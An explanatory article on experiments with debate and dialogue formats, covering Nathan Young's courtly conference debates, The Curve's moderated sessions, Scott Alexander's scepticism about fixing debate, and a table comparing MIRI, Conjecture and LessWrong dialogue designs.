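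Nathan Young tried some new formats at conferences and described the results in *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest* (2025). At LessOnline, a gathering for bloggers, he ran "courtly" debates lasting about ten minutes. A king or queen chose the topic, two knights argued about it and a fool asked questions. Young thought the knights cared much less about their own positions than debaters in other quick formats would have. He had wanted to shift status away from the debaters and felt he had partly succeeded, although the format was in many ways a role-playing game. When Habryka wanted a session on the future of the Democratic Party, Young persuaded him to ask the questions and have people speak to whatever interested him.

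Structured moderation at The Curve, a conference about AI, went less well. According to an AI-written summary on Longterm Wiki, the results were mixed and the debates took too long to reach substantive disagreement. These are all an organiser's impressions, and nobody seems to have tested what the audiences understood. Debates between players who don't mind losing an assigned argument may also reveal little about why real opponents disagree.

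By spring 2026, Alexander had become sceptical of attempts to improve debate, and he published a post called "Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work". The next day, someone launched a debate site called Refutree. In *Open Thread 432*, Alexander said he hadn't meant to sabotage it and linked to it as compensation, but joked that he couldn't review it because he hadn't tried it, "because it won't work". A commenter on his blog reported a more basic obstacle, which was that most people ignored the commenter's questions about which of several things they meant.

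### What the changes fixed

| Format | Moderation | Editing | Length | Veto | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's conversations, 2021 | Soares, usually with a light touch | Typos, message order and a few sentences | Twelve logs, about thirteen hours of reading | None announced | MIRI published the full series |
| Alexander and Yudkowsky, 2022 | None | Either speaker could edit | One afternoon | Either could remove material | Published |
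| Conjecture's discussions, 2022 | When possible | Light, with a summary added | About two hours each | Yes | Two of four published, then a pause |
| LessWrong's Debates, April 2023 | Ruby questioned two AI models | Allowed before publication | No set limit | Debaters could keep a debate private | A partly joking demonstration, then a new name |
| Dialogues, from October 2023 | Optional | Each speaker approves changes to their own words | Three or four exchanges before publication | Speakers agree to publish | Open to all users; later use unclear |
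| Young's courtly debates, by June 2025 | A king or queen and a fool | None, as people spoke aloud | About ten minutes | None | Young found debaters less attached to their positions |

The later designs are shorter and easier to navigate than the 2021 logs. Participants still began disputing vocabulary immediately, even when they had chosen their topics in advance. It also remained unclear how two experts can accept most of the same premises and reach very different probabilities.

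The shorter talks left little time to explore disagreements once the speakers had found them. Christiano and Alfour needed about an hour and a half to find one that both thought worth exploring, and Shah and Leahy found theirs as they were saying goodbye. The 2021 format had let Shah write out what he now understood by corrigibility and return the next day to have Soares check it. Christiano told Alfour that he would be happy to revisit their disagreement sometime, but Conjecture's series has no second session.
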